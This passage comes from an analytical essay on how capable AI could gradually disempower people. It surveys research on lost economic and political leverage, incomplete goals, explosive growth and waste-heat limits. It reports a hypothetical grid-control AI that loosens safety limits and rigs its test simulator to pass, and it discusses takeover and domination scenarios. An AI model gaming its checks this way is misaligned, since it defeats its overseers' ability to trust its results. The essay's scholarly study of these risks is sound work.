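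In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms therefore need people as workers and as customers. Someone who wants a cup of coffee can usually buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and she has money mainly because someone else needs her work.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator depends on police who could refuse an order to shoot. Cultural ideas have likewise needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

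AI could remove the need for people in all three. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. If an AI system can work that out too, the worker may have no other job to move to. Firms would have strong reasons to replace people, since software is cheap to copy and isn't subject to payroll taxes or workplace safety rules. Some of the damage could come early, because students who expect a job to vanish won't train for it. Employers would then have fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI.

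Capable systems would also be better at acting on the harmful incentives institutions already have. Media companies, for example, profit from whatever holds people's attention, even if it makes them miserable. Once machines can create and pass on ideas, an idea may also spread because it suits machines. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. But people did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating.

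The best evidence for the argument comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Their governments rely less on taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues regard them as an example of rulers who can take less notice of citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people are another difficult case for the argument, since they do little paid work and many rich countries still treat them fairly well. A defender could answer that pensioners have working children and that most workers expect to grow old themselves. Every society so far has needed its people, so neither example settles what would happen in one that hardly needed them.

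### How the drift could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture can spread harm as easily as they correct it. Governments regulate companies, and voters can replace governments, but companies can also influence both. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking.

Solving a problem in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI firms to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so they would have less to bargain with if it stopped listening to them. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they see and read.

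All of this could happen without an AI system seeking power, because companies adopt AI to keep up with rivals, and states to keep up with other states. A country that kept people in charge of its economy and army might fall behind one that did not. This argument is the most developed version of the response reading of the value-independence claim. The AI systems' values matter little as long as the systems are cheap and do what their owners ask. The owners' values still matter, because the pressure would be much weaker if all the owners wanted to keep people in charge and could trust one another to do so.

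Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Suppose people command 70 of every 100 units that an economy produces. If the economy grows tenfold and their share falls to 10%, they command 100 units, so they are richer than before but direct little of what happens. But AI firms also need land and energy. If their bidding tripled the price of food and housing, people's 100 units would buy only as much of these as 33 did before, less than half of what their original 70 could buy. The same fall in share could therefore leave people comfortable or struggling, depending on how much they compete with machines for the same resources.

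### Advice that narrows choice

Something similar could happen to a single person who takes good advice. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the means to achieve them. They argue that an AI system that tries only to satisfy a person's intentions will tend to reduce that person's agency, because people with simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy.

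Their first simulation shows how an adviser can develop a preference that the person does not share. The person chooses at random among four actions:

- one that always pays 1
- one that pays 4 a quarter of the time
- one that pays 10 a tenth of the time
- one that pays 100 one time in a hundred

The four options are each worth 1 on average, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. But an AI that learned from watching the person ranked them first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because its estimates changed with recent luck.

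In a second simulation, the value the person places on each of four options drifts at random. Over 10,000 steps, the person chooses all four with similar frequency. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the option it rates highest, which slightly raises the value the person places on that option. Although this increase is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, the person ends up choosing a single option.

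Such a small nudge can matter because random changes mostly cancel out. If each change moves an option's value one unit up or down at random, 10,000 changes will typically leave it about 100 units from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 units added to each change, always favouring the same option, would add 50 units over the same period, and its share of the total would keep growing.

The AI in this simulation is truthful, has no aims of its own and starts out knowing exactly what the person values. The person's reward is higher with the AI than without it. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that recommending an option makes it more attractive and that nothing counteracts this effect. Real people get bored with the same restaurant, ask their friends or stop trusting an adviser who always says the same thing.

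As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues suggest that AI systems should score advice partly by its effect on the value of the person's options, with a separate penalty for options that lose value. Suppose four options are worth 5 each, and some advice would raise one to 14 and cut the others to 2 each. The total would still be 20, so a simple sum would show no harm. If options that lose value count for only half, the total falls to 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 17. Somebody has to set the size of the penalty, and a large one would rule out some good advice. For example, it might rule out advice to train as a doctor, which closes off many other careers, even though people are often glad they did it.

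People may also fail to notice that their choices have narrowed. Großmann points out that AI systems can shift the values by which people judge them. If an adviser has gradually taught its users to want what it recommends, they will rate it highly in a satisfaction survey.

### Power over people and power to do things

None of these arguments involves a machine taking power from people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If automated trading made food prices so erratic that families could no longer plan, they would lose some control even though no machine was controlling them.

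Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws a related distinction between power over others and the power to achieve things. Power over others means being able to get them to do what they otherwise would not. It isn't always objectionable. A basketball team, for example, may be glad to have a coach who decides how it trains. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate, and in that case one party's gain is another's loss. In contrast, several people can gain the power to achieve things at the same time. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the cured patients can do more too.

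The distinction matters for instrumental convergence because that thesis is basically about the power to achieve things. Bales notes that it does not directly imply that people would lose power. They could still lose it if AI systems took resources that people needed or reshaped the world in ways that suited people badly. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. Relative disempowerment looks much like disenfranchisement without incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment involves both.

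Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems seek power and do not care whether people flourish. Even so, he finds that domination would require a rather delicate balance, with systems strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need their labour or fear their interference. Much stronger systems might have no reason to dominate people.

This would not reassure Kulveit and colleagues, who worry precisely about people no longer being needed. AI systems could harm people without needing to control them, just as builders can drain a marsh without controlling its frogs. Bales himself notes that if people have nothing to offer AI systems, the systems have one less reason not to harm them.

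### An older argument about technique

The idea that efficient methods transform a society, whatever people use them for, is much older than AI. Max Weber described a long process of rationalisation, in which calculation, written rules and trained officials replaced custom and personal loyalty. He thought that bureaucracy outperformed earlier forms of administration and would work for anyone who controlled it. He observed that an occupying army need only replace the top officials, and the rest will carry on. He also argued that the Puritans had chosen a life of disciplined work for religious reasons, while later generations had to live that way whatever they believed.

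The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further in a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, from assembly lines to propaganda, and he argued that technique had come to follow its own logic rather than human purposes. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined such claims in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and described how people adjust their ends to suit their means. For example, a school may end up teaching whatever its tests can measure. All three men wrote about societies in which people still did the work, so someone could always refuse, strike or resign. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if people no longer did the work and could no longer resist in these ways.

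### Would people let it happen?

Critics of this tradition accuse it of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the same criticism of gradual disempowerment. He argues that the scenario includes feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. It also assumes that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although conflict is a normal part of social change. Workers who lose their jobs can organise, voters can elect governments that ban or tax AI, and people can come to resent a technology pressed on them.

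Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also stresses that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Expecting very powerful AI could therefore cause an abrupt break in social life, which he calls a social singularity, before any such system exists. Different countries might then develop differently, and some trends might reverse.

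The charge is not entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because whoever ignores the limits gains an advantage, and they say nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process. The two sides mainly disagree about whether competition between firms and states is stronger than politics within them. Neither side has measured this, and the answer probably varies from country to country.

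Jedlička's objection to extrapolation is stronger, because incentives can favour a change without making it inevitable. If his alternative is right, the effects of AI could still be large and sudden, but they would differ between societies, which counts against the idea that AI would cause much the same change everywhere.

Another objection is that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while accepting that AI is transformative and improving quickly. Even if a model outperforms a hospital's doctors, the hospital has to sort out records, training and legal liability before it can hand over diagnosis. Großmann agrees with an earlier version of this view, that people and institutions mediate the effects of AI, but adds that institutions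 can create new risks as they adapt to new capabilities.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence, so slowness alone does not answer their argument. It mainly helps by giving unions, courts and parliaments time to counter the loss. People would have to use that time to protect their position, though, and a slow loss may alarm them less than a sudden one.

People might also have little reason to mind losing influence if they become richer. Most people already have almost no say in how the world develops, and they don't think their lives are worse for it. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but the cultures remain marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a similar outcome for human culture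 as a whole would not obviously be bad in itself.

Their best answer is that people who live well only because more powerful institutions provide for them have little protection if those institutions change. Owning wealth may not protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country and still lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But many of these families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they will end up poor. The objection succeeds against the view that a loss of relative power is a catastrophe in itself. It is weaker if the loss is permanent, because people could then do nothing to correct things if they later got worse.

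### Would a benevolent system hold back?

A superintelligence that cared about people might see all these dangers and restrain itself, just as parents who want their children to become capable adults leave them to do their own homework. If people value making their own decisions, a system that wanted what they want would take this into account. It could offer several options instead of one, refuse to run election campaigns and leave some problems for people to solve. It would also foresee better than any human adviser how its help might make people dependent.

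The mere availability of a highly capable AI system would change the purpose of people's efforts. Suppose a chemist has spent ten years looking for a drug that the system could identify in a minute. Her work loses much of its point if the system tells her, but if it keeps quiet out of respect for her work, patients die in the meantime and she may suspect that she is being humoured. Bostrom explores this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), distinguishing a world in which people no longer need jobs from one in which they hardly need to do anything, because technology could do even their exercising, shopping and child-rearing better. He thinks people could still find purpose, for instance in games and in traditions that only have value if people carry them on themselves.

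Responsibility would change too. A doctor who ignored a reliable system and lost a patient would have to explain why she had ignored it, so doctors would soon have to consult the system. The system would also be responsible for what it chose not to do. Once it could stop a river from flooding, letting the river flood would be a decision. A benevolent superintelligence therefore could not avoid having large effects, but what they were would depend on its values. A system that cared most about health would give a chemist the answer she was looking for, while one that cared most about achievement might let her go on looking.

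A different problem arises if the system can do things that people cannot understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this problem through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. He asks whether the arrangement would turn out well by the ants' own standards, leaving aside how it could have come about.

In several of the memoirs, the humans' restraint harms the ants. The first humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the colonies start to die. Later humans learn about the fungus responsible, but they are allowed only to continue their old tasks, or only to share information, or only to take actions an ant could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

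Humans with more freedom transform the world. In one memoir, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. In another, the anthill is sacred but humans may change anything else, and they fill Mars with laboratories and expand across the galaxy to keep the ants safe. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. The council has an engineer build spaceships that carry ants at close to the speed of light, so they can watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace.

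The stories suggest that people might have to choose between a system whose help they understand and a system that helps them as much as it can. How far this applies to AI depends on how much its understanding exceeds theirs. Nobody can explain a fungus to an ant, but a patient can learn what an infection is, or at least notice that a drug has worked. People also deal with organisations whose combined knowledge far exceeds that of any customer. Conitzer considers whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough effort and help, but he doubts it, partly because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it.

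Conitzer also thinks people could feel easier about leaving decisions to a superintelligence if there were moral facts for it to discover. But he wonders whether they would accept the result if the right thing to do turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

### How experts rate the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) roughly compare the danger from AI systems with bad goals with the dangers discussed here. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The 272 participants considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk within their expertise, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or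 a permanent authoritarian regime.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 11% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. For AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, the estimates are about 17% and 9%. With precautions, the estimate for loss of human agency is between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and it was not among the five that stayed above 10%.

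The experts therefore regarded power in the hands of whoever owns the best AI as about as dangerous as AI with the wrong goals. The gap of one or two points between them is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for concentrated power without extra precautions is 12% to 25%. The estimates themselves may also be unreliable, because the participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and people who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. The study counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so a catastrophe in this sense can be far milder than the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

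The lower rating for lost agency is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because five years is a short time for a gradual process. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their scale may suit sudden harms better than slow social change. The ratings are more informative about concentrated power, which was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions. One participant said that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone will not easily reverse this. Making AI more obedient to its owners would not help and could strengthen their position.

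## Models of optimisation, growth and energy

An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly can destroy things the owner cares about but forgot to mention. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a system whose goal depends on only some of the things it can change will often push the rest to extreme values. A self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport quickly has no reason to spare its passengers a rough ride. Simple models can show when leaving things out of a goal does serious damage. Other models estimate how fast an economy run largely by AI might grow, and how soon it would run out of land or overheat the planet.

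### Dividing up the land

Suppose a machine has to divide 100 units of land between its own projects, x, and wilderness, y. If its utility is simply x, it leaves no wilderness. Giving wilderness some weight may not change this. With a utility of 0.9x + 0.1y, the machine gains 0.9 and loses 0.1 for every unit it clears, including the last, so it clears everything. It would do the same if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49.

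The result changes if each kind of land becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. With a utility of 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y, one more unit of projects is worth 0.9/x and one more unit of wilderness 0.1/y. These are equal when x is 90 and y is 10, so the machine stops there. The other formula with the same weights leaves no wilderness, so a small difference in the form of a machine's values decides whether any survives. This counts against a strong form of the value-independence claim. But all three machines take at least 90 units, so the example is compatible with the claim that the effects would be large.

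More capability can also change the result. A machine with a utility of 0.1x + 0.9y leaves all the land wild. If better technology makes its projects ten times as productive, its utility becomes x + 0.9y, and it clears all the land. The same improvement doesn't change the choice of the machine with logarithmic utility, because ln(10x) is ln x plus a constant.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that a slight error in a goal can matter just as much when the goal takes time to reach. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 100 for each house it finishes, and each house takes 50 days, so it averages 2 a day. If training has also taught it to value each day spent gathering materials at 5, it does better by those values if it keeps gathering materials and never builds a house.

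### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, people care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each. They give a machine a goal that includes only some of these features. The main assumptions are:

- The goal never changes, and the machine always wants more of what it includes.
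- All the features compete for limited resources, so having less of one makes room for more of another.
- The machine eventually does as well by its goal as the world allows.

If the machine settles on a final state, every feature that its goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. If any such feature were above that level, the machine could reduce it to gain a little more of something its goal includes.

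People might still gain more from the machine's work than they lose. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must always become impossible or undesirable. Second, some neglected feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when extra amounts of each feature matter less to people the more of it they already have.

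The paper's example is software that recommends posts on a website. The designer cares about the total of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The software's goal includes only revenue and engagement. As it raises these, the total can climb to 20, with each feature at 5, so someone who checked the site at this stage would think the software was working well. If the software carries on until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1.

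The loss is limited in this version because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. It is also limited for land if people value it at √x + √y, since clearing all the wilderness reduces the value from 14.1, for an even split, to 10. But if they value it at ln x + ln y, losing the last of the wilderness is infinitely bad. The theorem's most alarming conclusion therefore depends on how badly losing something completely would affect people, which is easier to judge for breathable air than for a particular moor.

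The second assumption also rules out cases in which a neglected feature helps the machine. For example, a machine whose only goal was to supply clean water might protect the forest around its reservoir, though it would have less reason to once it could build a good enough filter.

People can avoid the loss by making the machine leave everything outside its goal as it is, but this is hard to specify because the list of such things is long and partly unknown. They can also keep updating the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the machine never sacrifices more than it needs to and people always tell it to pursue the features that currently matter most to them. But the machine must not change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing its goal. A superintelligence might well meet neither condition.

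### When almost any goal goes wrong

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the danger from machines that score outcomes by a fixed goal comes from competence. In their example, a robot that moves at random falls over and lies on the floor, while a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, and the result may look nothing like the world people know. They therefore count an outcome as catastrophic if it is much worse for people than the result of having a machine that acts at random.

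They also describe an AI that runs the software for an electricity grid and aims to have few outages and pass regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its developers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but couldn't list every possible trick in advance.

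Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain to be safe. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the developers must pick out. They need many because most will turn out to be unattainable. For example, if one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the developers need about a million of them, or 10 million bits in total. That is just over a megabyte, which would be easy to supply, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far larger, perhaps terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

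The proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This is hard to believe of current AI systems. A system that has learned that people dislike blackouts in Leeds would presumably expect them to dislike blackouts in Lyon. In a second version, the machine can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably still be enormous. They also assume that nearly all outcomes are worth almost nothing to people, which builds in part of the conclusion.

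If they are right, most fixed goals of this kind would be bad for people when pursued by a very capable system, though a less capable system with the same goal could be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a goal with very little information about people's preferences can bring some benefit if developers limit how hard the system pursues it, for instance by stopping its training early. The theorem does not cover systems that evaluate their own actions directly, such as those that imitate people.

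### From AI workers to faster growth

An AI that aimed to acquire as much land as possible would need equipment, energy and time to do it. Economists have models of how quickly an economy can produce more equipment and energy. In most of these models, the supply of workers limits growth, because companies can use their profits to buy more machines but not to produce more people. If AI could do people's work, companies could use their profits to increase the supply of labour as well.

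Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask in *Explosive growth from AI automation* whether this could produce explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. Output doubles in about 23 years at the 3% annual growth typical today, and would double in less than three years at 30%.

One of their models has the form

Y = A × K<sup>β</sup>

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output directly and also doubles the resources available for research. On estimates for the United States, the extra research eventually improves technology by a factor of 2<sup>0.32</sup>, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2.5, more than the inputs did, which leaves more to invest and speeds up growth. If β is 0.6, output rises by a factor of only 1.9 and growth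 slows down. Growth speeds up only if β is above 0.68.

Above that line, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. If the first doubling took 20 years, the second 10, the third 5 and so on, output would become infinite after 40 years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and expect friction to bend the curve into an S shape long before then. The model is more useful as a reason to expect acceleration than as a guide to when it would stop.

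Erdil and Besiroglu's second model assumes no technological progress, but growth can still exceed 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough to build and run. They put the cost at about $15,000 per worker, based on 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that price, growing that fast would require the economy to invest about 20% of its income, which is a normal rate for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its income. But hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years. These figures exclude robot bodies, and Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each.

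Robots could also build the factories that build more robots, which some writers call an industrial explosion. If a group of robots could copy itself and its factory every year, the number of robots would grow by 100% a year. People already use machines to make machines, though growth is slower. Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Delineating the technosphere*, find that the total mass of buildings, infrastructure, machines and other artefacts in use has grown by more than 3% a year since 1900, and is now about a trillion tonnes. If that mass grew by 30% a year, people and machines would have to add 300 billion tonnes in the first year, nearly as much as all the rock, soil and other material that machines now move in a year. An economy can grow without getting heavier, for example by writing better software, but an industrial explosion would need a great deal of mining.

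*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, combines several of these steps. Investment buys computing power and research, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes some limits on this growth, such as chip prices that rise if everyone tries to buy at once and a cap on total computing because of heat. Users can change the assumptions and compare the results. The model leaves out any shortage of training data and assumes a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work might appear as old ones disappear.

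Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, has been growing about tenfold a year. By their estimate, chips improve by a factor of about 1.5 each year, investment in them grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become about three times as efficient, which multiply to about 11. Effective computing power is only an input to AI, though, and the whole economy need not grow at anything like the same rate.

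### The tasks that remain

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2018 that even when nearly everything else is automated, growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. For example, a builder who can get a perfect design in a second still has to wait for the concrete to set. Erdil and Besiroglu try to measure the strength of this objection.

Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of 90% of tasks, and people do the other 10%. The effect depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, like one driver for each lorry. If f is the share of tasks left to people, and all the workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones, then in Erdil and Besiroglu's model output rises by a factor of

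(1/f)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

If those workers can't move, the gain is smaller by a factor of f:

| Elasticity, σ | Gain if workers move | Gain if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 1/3 | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Almost 0 | 10-fold | None |

Even strict bottlenecks therefore allow a tenfold gain if office workers can retrain as nurses and electricians, but much of the gain disappears if they can't. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. These describe the present economy, and nobody knows whether they would apply to one in which AI did most of the work.

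The gain also has to come quickly to count as explosive. A hundredfold increase over 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year, but over 50 years it would mean less than 10% a year. China, the best recent precedent for fast growth, grew by around 10% a year for a long period while catching up with richer countries.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about even. Other forecasts are far lower. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares studies whose forecasts range from a gain of a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth and human extinction. Much of the difference comes from what each study means by AI. The low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence. The high estimates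 are the relevant ones here because they assume an AI that can replace people in nearly all work. However, they apply economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

### Running out of room

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that land and energy would not prevent a period of explosive growth, because plenty of both remains. Towns and other built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. But if built-up land grew in step with output at 30% a year, it would cover all of it in 16 years. The argument is a sound reply to the claim that such growth could not start, but it also shows how much of the living world the growth could use up before a shortage of land stopped it.

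An analysis of energy use leads to a similar result. According to Galbraith and colleagues, people use about 20 terawatts (TW) of primary energy, which counts the energy in fuel before any losses in power stations and engines. Nearly all of this ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight and stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount back into space. If people add heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

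Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple formula for this warming:

ΔT = T<sub>0</sub> × [(1 + q)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

T<sub>0</sub> is the Earth's present average temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero, and q is the waste heat divided by the sunlight absorbed. Starting from 20 TW, steady growth in energy use would have these effects:

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
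|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 139 | 16 |
| 8.6% | 6°C | 212 | 24 |
| 72% | 42°C | 284 | 32 |

Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6°C could be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 42°C, the planet could start to lose its water to space. The formula leaves out most of the ways warming could cause more warming, so the real dates would probably be earlier.

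Waste heat from human energy use has little effect on the global climate today. Averaged over the Earth's surface, it comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. If it grew to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, it would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as greenhouse gases now, and switching to clean nuclear power would not reduce it. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, and at that rate waste heat would reach the 1% level in just over 200 years.

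This part of the argument does not depend on an AI's values. A terawatt warms the planet equally whether it powers hospitals or calculates digits of pi, so systems with very different goals would have the same effect on the climate if they used energy on the same scale.

### Ways round the heat limit

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the final limit at a surface temperature of 100°C and argues that efficiency can't avoid it, which is true if energy use keeps growing exponentially. If engineers cut waste heat to a tenth for the same energy use, each date in the table would be delayed by 78 years at 3% growth and by less than nine at 30%. Efficiency could also let the economy grow without using more energy, but this is uncertain because people often respond to efficiency by producing more, which economists call the rebound effect. O'Neill and colleagues expect this effect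 to outweigh any savings from AI.

Solar power adds less heat because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Panels warm the planet only by absorbing light that would otherwise have gone back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that, under ideal assumptions, this adds at most 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Real panels add more heat per unit of power because they turn only part of the light into electricity.

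Solar panels also need a lot of space. If they produced an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night, supplying 1,220 TW (1% of absorbed sunlight) would take about 30 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Africa. A system could avoid overheating the planet by using solar power and still leave little room for forests or farms. It might put the panels on the sea instead, which would affect marine life.

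Another option is to reflect a little more sunlight, for instance with mirrors in orbit. That would offset the warming but give whoever controlled the mirrors a good deal of power over the climate.

Moving industry off the Earth would remove the limit, provided that the energy was also used in space. Power beamed down by satellites would still turn into heat on the ground. Even in space, growth could not continue at these rates for very long, because human energy use would equal the Sun's entire output after about 1,030 years at 3%, or 117 years at 30%.

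### AI's footprint today

AI is still a small part of human energy use. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. This is an average of 0.047 terawatts (TW), around a quarter of 1% of the 20 TW of energy that people use. That share would be somewhat higher if it included the energy lost in generating the electricity, and lower if it counted only the computers that run AI.

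The agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of 15% a year. After about 43 years of growth at that rate, data centres would use as much energy as all of humanity does now. Investment in computing has been growing much faster than 15% a year, so the 2024 figure probably understates present use.

Data centres account for an even smaller share of water use. The agency estimated that they use about 560 billion litres (0.56 cubic kilometres) a year, including the water used by the power stations that supply them. People take around 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and underground. Even if data centres needed ten square kilometres of land per gigawatt, they would cover less than 500 square kilometres, or about 0.03% of the world's built-up land.

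Global shares can hide large local effects. Data centres used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and a single new site may have a noticeable effect on a town with little water. But AI's own demand for energy, water and land is still far from transforming nature. The argument that it could do so depends on growth that has not yet happened.

### Who wants the growth?

These models calculate what would happen if someone wanted an economy to grow. They don't show that a superintelligence would want this. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner invests to maximise a typical household's consumption over time, with less weight on later years. Neither wilderness nor leisure counts towards the planner's goal.

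*GATE* builds on a standard framework in which values affect the speed of growth as well as its direction. In the simplest version, consumption grows at a rate of

(r − δ)/θ

Here r is the return on investment, δ is the planner's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose AI raises the return to 40% a year and impatience is 2%. With a θ of 1, which corresponds to the logarithms in the land example, consumption grows explosively, at 38% a year. With the same technology but a θ of 4, it grows by only 9.5% a year.

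A defender of the value-independence claim can reply that no planner is in charge, and that rivalry between firms and states, or the usefulness of resources for many goals, would drive investment anyway. These are reasons to expect growth, but they do not follow from the growth models.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that developing highly capable AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth. This inference from companies' goals to their systems' goals is too quick, because a company that wants to grow may still build a system whose only goal is to answer questions well. Such a system would still contribute to growth if its owners used it for that purpose.

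Their alternative is an economy that aims for enough instead of as much as possible, with legal caps on resource use. A cap can have the same effect as better values. In the land example, a law that reserved 10 units for wilderness would make the machine that cares only about x leave exactly as much wilderness as the one with the logarithmic objective, but the first machine would gain from getting the law repealed.

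## What the human record shows

Humans are the only species observed to surpass everything around them in knowledge and planning. For most of their history they were one large animal among many. Today they largely determine how many elephants and whales there are, though they mostly didn't set out to. If this would have happened whatever humans valued, that is some reason to expect that an AI that surpassed humans would gain similar influence whatever its values.

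### Weighing the mammals

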